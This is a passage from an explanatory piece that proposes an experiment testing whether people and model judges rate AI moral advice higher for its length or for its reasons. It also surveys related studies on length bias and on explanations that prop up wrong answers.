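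This answer is 25 words long, like the original short answer, but it has no room to explain that the father's wish for secrecy would matter less if the illness were hereditary. The fifth answer would be as long as the elaborated one but give bad reasons, for example that younger siblings have no claim to family news and that people who learn late grieve less. These reasons should sound plausible, because raters can easily reject absurd ones such as Landes and colleagues' sentient laptops.

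Before the experiment, a panel of ethicists would check that the padding adds no reasons, that the two fuller answers cover the same points, and that the bad reasons really are bad. Laypeople, other ethicists and several model judges would then rate the answers from 1 to 7. Each human rater would see only one randomly chosen version per dilemma, while model judges could score every version separately.

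The three views, in their simplest forms, predict different ratings.

| Answer | Length itself raises ratings | Raters prefer another quality, such as tone | Longer answers are better because of their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few considerations | Low | Same as the others | Low |
| Short, many considerations | Low | Same as the others | Fairly high |
| Long, few considerations | High | Same as the others | Low |
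| Long, many considerations | High | Same as the others | Highest |
| Long, bad reasons | High | Same as the others | Lowest |

On the middle view, ratings should not differ, because all five answers have a similar tone. To test this view properly, researchers would also write each answer in two styles, ChatGPT's usual one and a columnist's. If tone explains the ratings, the same style should get higher ratings in every row. If raters instead prefer balance, the test is less clear, because an answer that mentions more considerations may also seem more balanced.

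The views also lead to different predictions about groups of raters. If raters use length as a shortcut, padding should raise ratings most among laypeople who know little about the subject and least among ethicists. If raters reward reasons, all the groups should prefer the elaborated answer to the padded one, and ethicists should rate the answer with bad reasons lower than the other groups do. A model judge with a length bias would score both the padded answer and the answer with bad reasons well above the short one. A judge that responds to reasons would agree more closely with the ethicists. The view about tone leads to no particular prediction about differences between groups.

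Both length and content would probably affect the ratings. Suppose the short answer with few considerations averages 4.5 and the padded one 4.8, while the short answer with many considerations averages 5.0 and the elaborated one 5.7. Padding then adds 0.3 points, and the extra considerations add 0.9 at the longer length. A researcher who had only the answers rated 4.5 and 5.7 might attribute the whole 1.2-point difference to length and remove it when adjusting for length. The 0.7-point difference between the two answers with many considerations would be harder to interpret, because the longer one also explains its considerations better.

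Detecting a 0.3-point effect would take about 400 ratings of each version if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5. This is feasible with laypeople. It would take about 100 ethicists rating twenty dilemmas each, and probably more, because ratings from the same person are not fully independent.

### Studies that cover part of the design

No published study appears to cover the whole experiment, but several cover parts of it. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel and colleagues deleted the argument from ChatGPT's advice, which removed the reasons but also made the advice shorter. Landes and colleagues came closer by keeping the length about the same, but they tested no short versions and recruited only lay participants.

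Studies of factual questions suggest how bad reasons might affect ratings of moral advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.81 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Some of that increase is unsurprising because the comparison answer had no explanation, but the explanations that raised the rating supported wrong answers.

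In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models, almost the same mix of raters as in the proposed experiment, to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) tested 99 people's trust in a model's suggestions, some of which came with deliberately false explanations. In their comments, participants said that concise responses increased their trust and irrelevant information reduced it. They cited a lack of explanation as a reason for both more and less trust, so people may disagree about whether a suggestion needs reasons.
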